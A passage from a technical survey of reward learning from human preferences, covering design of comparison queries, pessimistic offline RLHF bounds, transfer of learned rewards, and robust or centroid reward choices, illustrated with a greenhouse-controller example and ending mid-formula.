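
The matrix I measures how much information the answers give about each combination of weights. If two options' feature vectors differ by z, the variance of their estimated reward difference is about zᵀI⁻¹z for large samples. When every option has its own feature, I is the weighted Laplacian, and this variance is the effective resistance between the two options once the learner has removed the free constant.

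A good design keeps the variance low for every z that matters. Suppose the grower cares about two features, plant growth and energy saved. The learner can compare days that differ by one unit of growth, one unit of energy saved, or one unit of both, and all these comparisons are near-ties. If the learner divides N answers evenly between the first two kinds, the variance is 8/N for a one-unit difference in either feature but 16/N for a one-unit difference in both. If it divides them evenly among all three kinds, the variance is 8/N for all three differences.

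By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, a classic result on the design of experiments, no design has a smaller worst-case variance than this. For near-ties, the optimal design has a largest variance of 4d/N, however many comparisons are available. Nine separate rewards have eight free parameters, so d = 8 and the limit is 32/N, or 4/m with 8m answers. No design can do better, because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. Comparing all 36 pairs equally often comes close at R_max = 1, with a variance of 4.5/m.

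Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, apply the theorem to preference data for language models. They start with many prompts and several responses to each, all with known features. Their method, ODPO, computes an almost optimal design over all pairs of responses to the same prompt. It uses the design to choose all T pairs before seeing any labels, sends them to human labellers in one batch, and then fits the weights by maximum likelihood with a penalty on large weights.

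They assume that the weight vector and all feature vectors have length at most 1. The rewards of any two responses then differ by at most 2, and p(1 − p) is at least 0.105. Each answer therefore carries at least about 40% of the information it would carry if the two responses had equal rewards, so the design can safely ignore the unknown probabilities.

The result bounds the loss from choosing the response with the highest estimated reward, measured at the worst prompt. When T is at least d², the expected loss is at most of order d/√T, ignoring logarithms. Scheid and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below d·e⁻⁵/(4√T) when d is at least 16. The two bounds shrink at the same rate, but their constants are very different. With 16 features, the upper bound doesn't fall below 2, the largest possible loss, until T reaches about 945,000, and it is still more than 70,000 times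 the lower bound there.

The same step in the proof also limits the error in the reward difference between any two responses to the same prompt, although the theorem itself is about choosing good responses. ODPO therefore gives a form of global accuracy within the stock. This guarantee doesn't cover reward differences between responses to different prompts, or new responses with unusual features. The learner must also have the whole stock at the start. Scheid and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that the loss shrinks to zero if prompts arrive one at a time and an adversary picks them.

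### Bounds for neural networks

A neural network learns its own features, so the learner can't write down the x_k in advance. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) derives bounds for reward models that are smooth functions of d parameters. It assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the true reward.

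In place of x_k, they use the gradient g_k, which measures how much the difference between the two returns changes with a small change in each parameter. From N comparisons they form the matrix M = (1/N) Σ g_k g_kᵀ, evaluated at the true parameters. If its smallest eigenvalue, α, is positive, then √(ΔᵀMΔ), where Δ is the error in the parameters, has an upper bound that shrinks like √(d/N). For nonlinear models, an earlier bound by Zhu and colleagues contained a term that remained even with unlimited data. A second theorem replaces the true parameters with the learned ones, which is meant to let the learner compute the bound from its own data.

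Both theorems bound the error in the parameters, weighted by the data, so a large error in a parameter that hardly affects the compared trajectories adds little to the total. Dividing this bound by √α and multiplying it by the largest possible gradient gives a bound on the error in the return of every possible trajectory, which is useful only if α isn't tiny. For a linear reward, M is the unweighted counterpart of the Fisher information matrix, so α plays the same role as λ₂ does for a graph.

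For large neural networks, α will usually be zero. Each comparison supplies only one gradient, so α is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters. HH-RLHF, a well-known preference dataset in the review by Fang and colleagues, has about 160,000 comparisons, while reward models for language models can have billions of parameters. More data wouldn't always help, because different parameters can produce the same rewards. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the rewards unchanged. This is harmless, but comparisons can't distinguish between the two sets of weights, so α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

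## Learning only what a good policy needs

A learner that keeps the error small for every state-action pair uses some of its answers to estimate rewards that never affect a decision. For example, if every policy worth considering heats a cold greenhouse, more answers about cold hours won't help the controller choose between those policies. The case for policy optimisation is that a learner can work out which rewards affect the choice of policy and ask only about those.

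### Questions that separate good policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can take only four steps in a small grid with walls, and it can ask the person to rate a cherry, an apple, some corn and a pear. Two routes could be the best one, and both include the cherry but not the pear, so the robot needs only the ratings of the apple and the corn to choose between them. A method that estimates every reward equally well would ask about all four foods.

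Daniel and colleagues (2015) and Wilde and colleagues (2020) had already chosen questions for their effect on the policy, but each of their methods handled one type of question. The method of Lindner and colleagues, IDRL, accepts both ratings and comparisons. It keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and repeats these steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the distribution and compute the best policy for each. These policies are the candidates.
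2. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that should reduce this uncertainty the most.
4. Update the distribution with the answer.

The expected return of a policy is the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it. When the learner subtracts one policy's return from another's, any reward that both collect equally often cancels. Suppose the robot's uncertainties about the four foods' rewards are independent, each with a variance of 1. The difference between the two routes' returns then has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the cherry leaves this variance at 2, an exact rating of the apple reduces it to 1, and exact ratings of both the apple and the corn reduce it to 0.

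Lindner and colleagues decided against designing IDRL to reduce uncertainty about which policy is best, because this would require a distribution over all policies. The learner would also waste questions on telling apart policies with almost the same return.

In their clearest experiment, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner could ask a simulated expert for 20 ratings of short clips of the robot's behaviour. The table shows how far the resulting policy fell short of the best one, so lower is better.

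| Method | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Highest expected improvement in reward | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, new candidates after every question | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates computed once | 7.6 | 12 |

The other methods queried all parts of the corridor equally often. IDRL started with clips near the beginning and moved farther along as its policy improved. Its policy was much better than theirs, although its learned reward was not necessarily more accurate overall.

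IDRL's advantage was smaller or less consistent in other experiments. In a driving simulator, it did only slightly better than the method that seeks the most information about the reward. In eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, it learned faster on average, but in a few tasks it did worse than asking random questions. It also needs far more computation because it keeps finding new candidate policies. In the swimmer corridor, it ran for about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods.

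The evidence for IDRL is experimental, and all of it comes from simulated answers.

### How an accurate estimate can give a bad policy

IDRL chooses its own questions. A learner with a fixed set of answers can't ask more questions to fill the gaps. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* what such a learner can still guarantee. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and they begin with one-step decisions.

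Let x_k again be the difference between the features of the two options in comparison k, and let M = (1/N) Σ x_k x_kᵀ for N comparisons. If Δ is the error in the maximum-likelihood weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(ΔᵀMΔ) ≤ C · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²N)),

where C is a constant and γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) could take for any allowed pair of options. (This form holds if the comparisons determine all the weights. Otherwise the bound has a small extra term.)

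The left-hand side is the typical error in the estimated reward gaps between options that people compared, so a learner can make this error small and still badly misestimate the reward of an option that rarely appears in the data.

Suppose the greenhouse is mild and the grower has compared idling (reward 4.0) with venting (3.0) 9,999 times, but heating (2.0) with venting only once. The grower chooses heating in that one comparison with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. If this happens and rewards must lie between 0 and 5, maximum likelihood puts heating's reward 5 above venting's, when it is actually 1 below. The typical error over all 10,000 comparisons is only about 0.06, but a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated reward, heats the greenhouse and earns 2 less than it would by idling. Its expected loss is therefore 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, and more comparisons of idling with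 venting don't reduce it.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this failure can persist for any amount of data. In their example with four actions, the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average for every N greater than 1. In their simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the data-weighted error shrank with more comparisons, but the greedy policy remained poor.

### Choosing the best guaranteed value

The remedy is pessimism, judging each policy by the lowest value that the data still allow. Comparisons determine only differences in value, so the learner measures every value relative to a common reference, which we take to be venting in the greenhouse example. With 95% confidence, idling is at least 0.96 better than venting. After a single answer in favour of heating, heating could still be 2.9 worse than venting, because the grower would then give that answer about 5% of the time. The pessimistic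 learner therefore idles, which is correct.

To see why this works in general, let V(π) be the true value of a policy π relative to the reference, and let W(π) be its lowest value under any plausible reward. The learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest W. If the true reward is among the plausible ones, then V(π̂) is at least W(π̂), which is at least W(π*), where π* is the truly best policy. The loss is therefore

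V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − W(π*).

The right-hand side depends only on the learner's uncertainty about the best policy. Uncertainty about bad policies doesn't matter, because it only makes the learner less likely to choose them.

In Theorem 3.2, Zhu and colleagues turn this into the bound

loss ≤ C · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²N)) · √(zᵀM⁻¹z),

where z is the average feature vector of the best policy minus that of the reference. The last factor is the coverage term, which is small if the comparisons contain plenty of information about how the best policy differs from the reference. The same guarantee holds relative to any other policy, so if the data cover a merely decent policy, the learner does nearly as well as that one.

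A bound on global accuracy depends on the largest value of the coverage term √(zᵀM⁻¹z) over all pairs of options. In the example, this term is about 1 for idling against venting and 100 for heating against venting. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help with heating, because its coverage term grows as √N and cancels the improvement from the first factor. The dataset therefore gives a strong guarantee for the policy but no useful guarantee for the full reward table.

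The same formula gives a rough estimate of how far a learner can reduce the number of answers it needs. If the answers are spread evenly over all 36 pairs of nine options, the squared coverage term is 8 for every pair. If nearly all the answers compare the best option with the reference, the term for that pair is about 1. The number of answers needed is proportional to this squared term, so it falls by a factor of about eight, or n − 1 for n options. But this assumes that whoever collected the data already knew roughly which option was best.

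Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the coverage term. When the number of features d is more than six and the sample size N is large enough, every method has a loss of at least order Λ√(d/N) on some problem where the coverage term is at most Λ.

Zhu and colleagues extend the result to comparisons of trajectories, provided the transition rule is known. In another common setting, people compare two actions by the total reward that would follow if the agent then acted optimally. For that setting, Zhu and colleagues leave open how to choose a policy pessimistically when coverage is poor.

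### Rewards that belong to whole trajectories

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends pessimism beyond rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The reward can come from any specified class of functions, such as neural networks, and can score a whole trajectory without being a sum of hourly rewards. The paper's algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function in the class that fits the answers almost as well as the best one. It then finds the policy with the highest guaranteed advantage over a reference set of trajectories.

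Zhan and colleagues guarantee that FREEHAND does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, and that the number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially. A version for unknown transition rules also estimates those rules. The guarantee doesn't extend to computing time, because finding the policy with the best worst-case performance is computationally hard in general. For practical use, they suggest a simpler version that replaces the strict limit on plausible rewards with a penalty.

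Accuracy over all state-action pairs has no meaning in this setting, because the reward for a whole trajectory can't always be split into a reward for each pair.

They also prove that coverage is harder to achieve with trajectory comparisons than with observed rewards. For example, suppose every recorded day has two mild hours, and the controller always idles in one and vents in the other. Both actions appear equally often, and a learner that saw the hourly rewards, 4 for idling and 3 for venting, would know that idling is better. But every day has a return of 7, so the grower chooses at random, and the learner can't tell from the answers whether to idle for both hours. The data must therefore include every action that a good policy takes, and the learner must also be able to infer from the comparisons how the policy's total return differs from that of other trajectories.

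A learner that can still act in the environment can collect better trajectories before asking people to compare them. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces a method that first gathers trajectories covering the range of features in the environment. People then compare these trajectories, all at the same time if enough people are available, and the method estimates the reward from their comparisons by maximum likelihood.

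The first stage doesn't depend on the reward, so the same trajectories can be used to learn several rewards. For example, two growers with different crops could judge the same recordings. This method is closer to reward identification than FREEHAND, because it covers all the features before anyone knows which ones matter. But it still covers only what the agent can reach by acting.

### Using an ordinary learning algorithm

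Many ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms have proven guarantees, but they require rewards as input. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) show how to use such algorithms when a person only answers comparisons.

Their interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions and one fixed trajectory, τ₀, produced by acting at random. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface checks whether the remaining candidates give roughly the same difference in reward between τ and τ₀. If they do, it returns that difference without a human comparison. If they don't, a person compares τ with τ₀ repeatedly, and the interface estimates the difference from the share of answers that favor τ, then discards the candidates that fit the estimate poorly. The same procedure works for single state-action pairs.

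Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best return, with the same number of interactions with the environment as it would need if it saw the rewards. The algorithm must tolerate small errors in the rewards, which they show is easy to arrange. If people compare single pairs, a standard algorithm for small tables needs on the order of

H³n/ε² episodes and H²n²/(α²ε²) comparisons,

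ignoring logarithms. Here each reward lies between 0 and 1, the reward table is the same at every step, and α is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into answer probabilities.

The number of comparisons needed depends on how complicated the reward is and how precise it must be, not on how long the algorithm trains. Once the candidate reward functions agree, the person doesn't need to make any more comparisons.

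Although the stated goal is a good policy, the interface must return an accurate reward for every state-action pair the algorithm queries. An algorithm that explores tries many bad actions before rejecting them, so in a small environment it may query nearly every pair it can reach. The resulting reward table can be far more complete than IDRL's, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

A learner that only needs a good policy still needs to know how people make mistakes. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learner doesn't know the function that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities, it may be unable to determine the best policy, even with only two possible functions. Suppose a person prefers a medium prize to nothing with probability 0.88, a large prize to the medium one with probability 0.73, and the large prize to nothing with probability 0.95. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the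 prizes are worth 2 and 3, so a 75% chance of the large prize is worth 2.25 and beats a certain medium prize. But another function fits the same three probabilities by assigning 0.73 to a gap of 0.5, 0.88 to a gap of 2, and 0.95 to a gap of 2.5. The prizes are then worth 2 and 2.5, so the gamble is worth only 1.88 and the certain medium prize is better.

### Large rewards

The factors γ and α can make these guarantees useless when rewards are large. If two options can differ by R, the smallest p(1 − p) is about e⁻ᴿ, and the number of comparisons in the bounds grows like 1/γ² or 1/α², which is about e²ᴿ. The best and worst days in the greenhouse differ by 20, so the factor is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. (The lemma of Zhu and colleagues gives a smaller exponent, but this appears to be a slip, because their later theorem on rankings covers the same case and has the larger one.)

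Identifying the reward is difficult here because directly measuring a gap of 10 to a standard error of 1 takes about 22,000 answers. Learning a good policy is often easier, because with a gap that large a single answer almost certainly favours the better option.

The learner can still need exponentially many answers if it compares the wrong trajectories. Suppose two trajectories have returns 10 and 9 higher than that of a poor reference. To estimate the gap between them with a standard error of 0.5, the learner needs about 20 answers if it compares them directly, but about 240,000 if it compares each with the reference. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues has this weakness because it compares its trajectories, which usually improve, with a fixed one generated by random behaviour.

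*Avoiding exp(r) scaling in RLHF through preference-based exploration* (Chen, Chen, Sun and Zhang, 2025) is about better ways to choose what to compare, and the exp(r) in its title refers to this exponential growth. Drago and colleagues cite it among recent guarantees for exploration with preferences. They note that most such theory concerns one-step decisions, and that theoretical understanding of decisions over several steps is still limited.

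Comparing options in a chain, where each is nearly tied with the next, avoids much of the exponential growth in the data needed to identify rewards, but only if there are options between the best and the worst.

### Comparing the costs

Reward identification seems much more expensive if one puts the published bounds next to each other:

| Result | Order of the number of comparisons | What ε limits | What people compare |
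|---|---|---|---|
| Drago and colleagues | n⁴H/(ε²V²) | Largest error in any reward | Any sequences of state-action pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | n²H²/(α²ε²) | Loss in return of the policy | Pairs that the agent has reached |
| Zhu and colleagues | dΛ²/(γ²ε²) | Loss in return of the policy | Pairs in an existing dataset |

The first two bounds can be compared by requiring every reward to be accurate to within ε/(2H), which ensures that the best policy for the learned reward loses at most ε. If the reward table is also the same at every hour, the method of Drago and colleagues has to learn it only once, and their bound becomes n⁴H²/(ε²V²), ignoring constant factors. If V and α are similar, this is n² times the bound of Wang and colleagues, or 81 times as many comparisons for the greenhouse.

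However, these are upper bounds, and the one for the chain is probably much too high. For rewards in a fixed range and large n, Han and colleagues' bound for a star is of order n/ε². On the same scale, that is nH²/ε², which is lower than the bound for learning only a good policy. The published bounds therefore don't show that policy optimisation needs less data for small tables. The experiments with IDRL and the coverage calculation, where the saving was a factor of n − 1, are better evidence.

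The learners also differ in how they can get trajectories. Drago and colleagues let the learner make them up and count only the person's answers. Wang and colleagues forbid this, because people may find made-up trajectories hard to judge, and they also count the episodes needed to reach each pair. They argue that learning the full reward before training the policy would require exploration at least as hard as reinforcement learning. This is a serious objection to reward identification when the learner has to produce its own trajectories, but less so when a simulator or a collection of recordings can supply them.

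Putting Zhu and colleagues' bound on this scale requires the value of Λ, which depends on the dataset and the best policy. The best policy is unknown, so the learner can't calculate Λ from the data alone.

### What the extra comparisons are for

Drago and colleagues argue in an appendix on the two goals that the extra comparisons are justified because the reward can be reused, which gives guarantees beyond one policy in one environment.

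Lindner and colleagues concede that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises, since they designed it for a single environment. They suggest choosing questions that lead to good policies across a range of environments. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) similarly proposes choosing questions according to how the reward will be used.

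These proposals allow an intermediate goal. If the grower thinks the roof vent might jam, the learner can look for the best policy both with and without a working vent. It then has to find out whether idling or heating is better in a hot greenhouse, which didn't matter while venting was possible. It still doesn't need the exact reward for every action in cold weather. But someone has to think of the jammed vent before the questions end, whereas a learner that has identified the whole reward table is also prepared for failures nobody listed.

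## Using a learned reward in a changed environment

When the roof vent jams or the weather changes, a controller with a reward table can work out a new policy without asking the grower anything, but it also needs the new transition rule, which isn't in the table. If every entry in the table is nearly right, there is a simple limit on how much reward the new policy can lose.

### Why the loss is at most 2Hε

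Suppose the learned reward r̂ differs from the true reward r by at most ε for every state-action pair and hour, after the learner removes the constants that comparisons can't reveal. Let d(s, a, h) be the probability that a policy π takes action a in state s at hour h. Lazzati and Metelli write the expected return as

J(π, r) = Σ d(s, a, h) · r(s, a, h),

where the sum runs over all states, actions and hours. The probabilities for each hour add up to one, so the error in that hour's expected reward is at most ε. The error in the whole return is therefore at most Hε. A new transition rule changes the probabilities d, but it doesn't change this limit.

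Let π* be the policy with the highest true return in the new environment, and π̂ the policy with the highest return under r̂. Then

J(π̂, r) ≥ J(π̂, r̂) − Hε ≥ J(π*, r̂) − Hε ≥ J(π*, r) − 2Hε.

The first and last steps use the bound on the error in a return. The middle step holds because no policy has a higher return than π̂ under r̂.

The factor of two is necessary because the learner may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one. Suppose ε = 0.2 and every state offers two actions whose true rewards differ by 0.39. A learner that rates the better action 0.2 too low and the worse one 0.2 too high picks the worse one every hour. Over five hours it loses 1.95, just under the bound of 2.

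The same argument works if the new environment rules out some policies, for example because of an energy budget, as long as π* and π̂ are the best of those that remain. The argument doesn't cover states or actions missing from the table.

### Constants and the length of an episode

Comparisons of five-hour days leave the reward with one undetermined constant per hour. Together, these constants add the same amount to every policy's return, whatever the weather, so they don't affect which policy is best.

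This is no longer true if the controller can end the day early by switching the greenhouse off at any time and earning 0 from then on. None of the true rewards is negative, so switching off never helps. But a learner that has compared only five-hour days might set the reward for idling in mild weather to 0 and shift all the others by the same amount. All the other rewards are then negative, so the controller switches a cold greenhouse off before the first hour and loses the entire expected return of 17.7.

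Setting the average reward to zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, causes less trouble here. It lowers every reward by 2, so the best action in each state still has a positive reward. If the vent jams, however, the best action in a hot greenhouse is idling, which has a learned reward of −0.5. With two hours to go, the controller switches a hot greenhouse off and loses 3.35 on average.

A constant that is too high can make an agent prolong its task. If a robot loses 1 for every step until it finishes, and the learned reward is 2 too high, the learned reward gives it 1 for every step instead, which rewards it for never finishing.

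Skalse and colleagues note that adding a constant to every reward is a form of potential shaping and does no harm in endless discounted episodes with no terminal states. Where episodes can end early, the learner can find the constants by comparing episodes of different lengths. If rewards vary by the hour, it needs one such comparison for each hour, repeated many times.

### When the old best path is blocked

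In the sealed greenhouse, where each action always produces the intended level and every day starts mild, the best policy idles all day and earns 20. Suppose the learner's table is correct except that it assigns 3.9 instead of 0 to heating a hot greenhouse. The error is harmless here because, under the learner's table, warming the greenhouse in the first hour and heating it for the other four returns 2 + 4 × 3.9 = 17.6, which is still less than 20.

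Now a heat wave makes every outcome one level warmer. Idling in a mild greenhouse makes it hot, venting keeps it mild, and a hot greenhouse stays hot whatever the controller does. These are the returns of four policies:

| Policy during the heat wave | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Idle, then heat for four hours | 19.6 | 4 |
| Idle, then vent for four hours | 18 | 18 |
| Vent for four hours, then idle | 16 | 16 |
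| Idle all day, as before | 10 | 10 |

The controller picks the first policy and earns 4 instead of 18. It would have done better keeping its old policy than planning a new one with the faulty table. If every entry had been accurate to within 0.2, the new plan would have lost at most 2.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

So far, the reward has depended only on the state, the action and the hour. A grower may also care what the action leads to, in which case the reward is R(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state. Expected rewards that are accurate in the old environment may then be useless in the new one.

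Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can have exactly the true expected rewards under the old transition rule τ₁, yet have any expected rewards we choose under the new rule τ₂ at every state-action pair whose transition probabilities have changed (Theorem 4.2). For each such pair, the proof solves two linear equations, one for the old expected reward and one for the new. These always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

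Suppose the weather changes so that idling in a mild greenhouse leads to a hot one slightly more often. The true reward is 4 whatever happens next, and the target is −5.

| Next state | Old probability | New probability | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Mild | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4 | 14 |
| Hot | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | −76 |
| Old expected reward | | | 4 | 4 |
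| New expected reward | | | 4 | −5 |

An expert's behaviour depends only on expected rewards, so no number of demonstrations in the old weather can distinguish these two reward functions. Data computable from the Q-function, which gives the expected return of taking an action in a state and then following a given policy, cannot distinguish them either. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such data are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer.

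This conclusion requires that rewards have no bounds, which allows values such as the −76 in the example. If rewards must lie between 0 and 5, the most harmful alternative gives 5 when the greenhouse stays mild and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is still 4 under the old transition probabilities and falls only to 3.5 under the new ones. So when rewards are bounded, data that determine only expected rewards still give a useful guarantee if the transition probabilities change very little.

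Bradley-Terry comparisons of fragments avoid the problem. They determine the reward of every possible transition, so they would distinguish the rewards 14 and −76 in the table. They don't determine the rewards of transitions that were impossible before the change, but the greenhouse with random weather has no such transitions.

A reward learned from comparisons of whole days is less safe to use, because those comparisons can't detect potential shaping. In the altered table for the sealed greenhouse, the extra 10 for heating in the first hour was always cancelled in the second hour, when the greenhouse was hot. If the heater breaks, heating leaves a mild greenhouse mild, so the extra 10 is never cancelled. The controller then heats in the first hour and earns 18 instead of 20. If the same error affects each of the first four hours, the controller earns only 12.

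Making the reward depend on the next state wouldn't solve this. Before the heater broke, heating a mild greenhouse always made it hot, so the learner has no data on the reward for heating a mild greenhouse that doesn't become hot.

Drago and colleagues avoid these difficulties by assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the next state and by letting the learner show impossible sequences. But Skalse and colleagues warn that the first assumption may be unwarranted. For example, if the grower judges heating by its usual result, a table that was exact before the change can be wrong afterwards.

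### Distances that ignore harmless differences

The largest error over all state-action pairs includes some differences that never affect the best policy, such as the difference made by doubling every reward. Researchers have proposed distances between reward functions that ignore such differences.

One is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021). It first replaces each reward function R with

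C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where γ is the discount factor, A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states from the same distribution. Any potential shaping in R cancels out of this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting functions over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ignores positive scaling because a correlation does.

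If a policy is optimal for one of two reward functions, its loss under the other is at most proportional to the EPIC distance between them. The distance doesn't depend on the transition rule, so the bound can apply to a changed environment. However, the bound also grows with how much more often the agent makes a transition than that transition appears in the distribution chosen for computing the distance. Because the distance is based on a correlation, it can be small despite a large error in a rare state. If the new environment often takes the agent to that state, the bound is weak.

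STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances introduced by Skalse, Farnik and colleagues in 2024, also ignores changes to R(s, a, s′) that leave the expected reward of every state-action pair the same. It is designed to measure worst-case regret, the most return one can lose by choosing one policy over another because the learned reward rates it at least as highly. Divided by the range of possible returns, this regret is bounded above and below by constant multiples of the STARC distance. EPIC has no such lower bound, because the EPIC distance between two reward functions can be positive even when they have the same expected rewards and so rank all policies identically.

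STARC is precise, but its distance depends on the transition rule, so its guarantee may not hold when the environment changes. In the old weather, the alternative reward in the table above has a STARC distance of 0 from the true one, although it gives idling an expected reward of −5 in the new weather. A guarantee for the new environment requires calculating the distance with the new transition rule. Both EPIC and STARC also require the true reward, so they can be used to test a learning method on problems with a known answer, but a learner can't use them to check its own table.

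### Choosing when several rewards fit

A learner may have to act while different rewards still fit the answers. Suppose the vent is jammed and the greenhouse is hot in the last hour of the day. The learner knows that idling earns 1.5, but heating could earn either 0 or 2. Under Skalse and colleagues' test, the data are insufficient because the two candidate rewards have different best actions.

Lazzati and Metelli object that this test ignores how much is at stake. They describe each use of a reward by a set of possible outputs x and a loss L(r, x), which is what output x would cost if r were the true reward. For planning in a new environment, the output is a policy and the loss is how far its return falls short of the best. Their robust choice is the output with the smallest worst-case loss,

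min over x of max over r in C of L(r, x),

where C contains all the rewards that fit the data. They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for that use.

In the example, idling can lose 0.5 and heating can lose 1.5. Heating with probability 1/4 and idling otherwise does better than either, with an expected loss of 0.375 under both candidates, so the uninformativeness is 0.375. A grower who can accept that loss doesn't need to answer any more questions. If one reward table lies within ε of every reward in C, planning with it loses at most 2Hε, so the uninformativeness is at most 2Hε for any transition rule.

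The paper's example of a robust choice contains a mistake. The example has three actions and two candidate rewards, (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0), where Δ is small. Always taking the first action loses at most Δ. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that taking the first two actions with equal probability is better, but this would lose 0.5 if the first candidate were correct. The robust choice takes the second action with probability Δ/(1 + Δ), which is about 9% for Δ = 0.1.

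In the experiment, a simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of items on a three-lane road, and the goal is to estimate how much she prefers a driver who always steers right to one who always steers left. The true difference in return is 0.39. After one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, the reward functions consistent with this feedback give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function in the set could be wrong by up to 1.64. Reporting the worst-case error is useful here because it shows that the six pieces of feedback don't establish which driver Alice prefers.

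### Why the best reward may not fit the data

If the output has to be a reward function, one would expect the robust choice to be a member of C. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this isn't always so. Suppose there are three actions, days last one hour, and two rewards fit the data:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second candidate | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

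An agent that plans with the first candidate takes action 1 and loses 1 if the second is correct. It loses the same amount if it plans with the second and the first is correct. A reward function that ranks action 3 highest is certainly wrong, but an agent that plans with it never loses more than 0.5. Adding all the weighted averages of the two candidates to the set doesn't help, because none of them makes action 3 the only best action.

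The same thing can happen when the goal is an accurate reward. Suppose the set consists of all weighted averages of (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). Each entry ranges from −1 to 1, so (0, 0, 0) is the only estimate whose error never exceeds 1 in any entry. It isn't in the set, because the entries of every member add up to at least 1.

If the loss is the largest error, or any other loss that behaves like an ordinary distance, choosing the robust reward over an arbitrary member of the set can at best halve the worst-case error. For planning, the improvement can be much greater. Suppose the learner knows only that a certain policy is optimal. The set then includes a reward that is the same everywhere, and an agent that plans with it might choose a policy that earns 0 when the best earns H. Planning with a reward that makes the known policy the only optimal one avoids this loss.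 This example applies only in the environment where the policy is optimal, because after the environment changes there may be no policy known to be optimal.

### Averaging the rewards that fit

A robust policy can be too cautious, and finding one for a new environment is computationally hard in general. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead propose minimising the average loss over the rewards that fit a set of demonstrations.

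This is easy once the learner knows the average reward, or centroid. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over many reward functions equals its return under their average. The learner therefore only has to plan with the centroid. In the hot greenhouse, the average of two equally weighted rewards for heating, 0 and 2, is 1. The controller idles, and its average loss is 0.25.

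The result depends on how the learner weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can make some expert policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. They instead limit the values and advantages that a reward produces (an action's advantage is how much better or worse it is than following the policy). Under this weighting, all the policies that an expert might demonstrate are equally likely.

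The centroids then have simple formulas. For an expert who always acts optimally, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. In states the expert never visits, the algorithm gives every action a reward of 1/A. For a standard model of a noisy expert, the centroid for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it.

An optimal expert in the sealed greenhouse idles all day, so in mild weather the centroid is 1 for idling and 0 for heating or venting, and it is 1/3 for everything else. In the heat wave, a controller that plans with this centroid idles once and is then stuck in a hot greenhouse, where all three actions have the same reward under the centroid. If it chooses among them at random, it earns 10.7 on average instead of 18. The centroid summarizes the demonstrations reasonably well, but they contain no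 information about hot weather.

The paper's simulations show another limit. The expert moves around a 10 × 10 grid, and the new environment reverses the four movement actions, so "left" moves the agent right. Planning with the centroid mostly makes the agent repeat the expert's actions. This is right if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but wrong if the expert was trying to reach a particular place.

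Lazzati and Metelli also prove a guarantee for any new transition rule. If the estimated centroid is within ε of the exact one, the best discounted returns under the two differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). This resembles the Hε limit for a fixed horizon. But the bound only covers error relative to the exact centroid, which may be far from what the expert wants.

### Comparisons as linear constraints

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, describe the set of fitting rewards by linear inequalities. If a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂, they require

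G(τ₂) − G(τ₁) ≤ ε_r,

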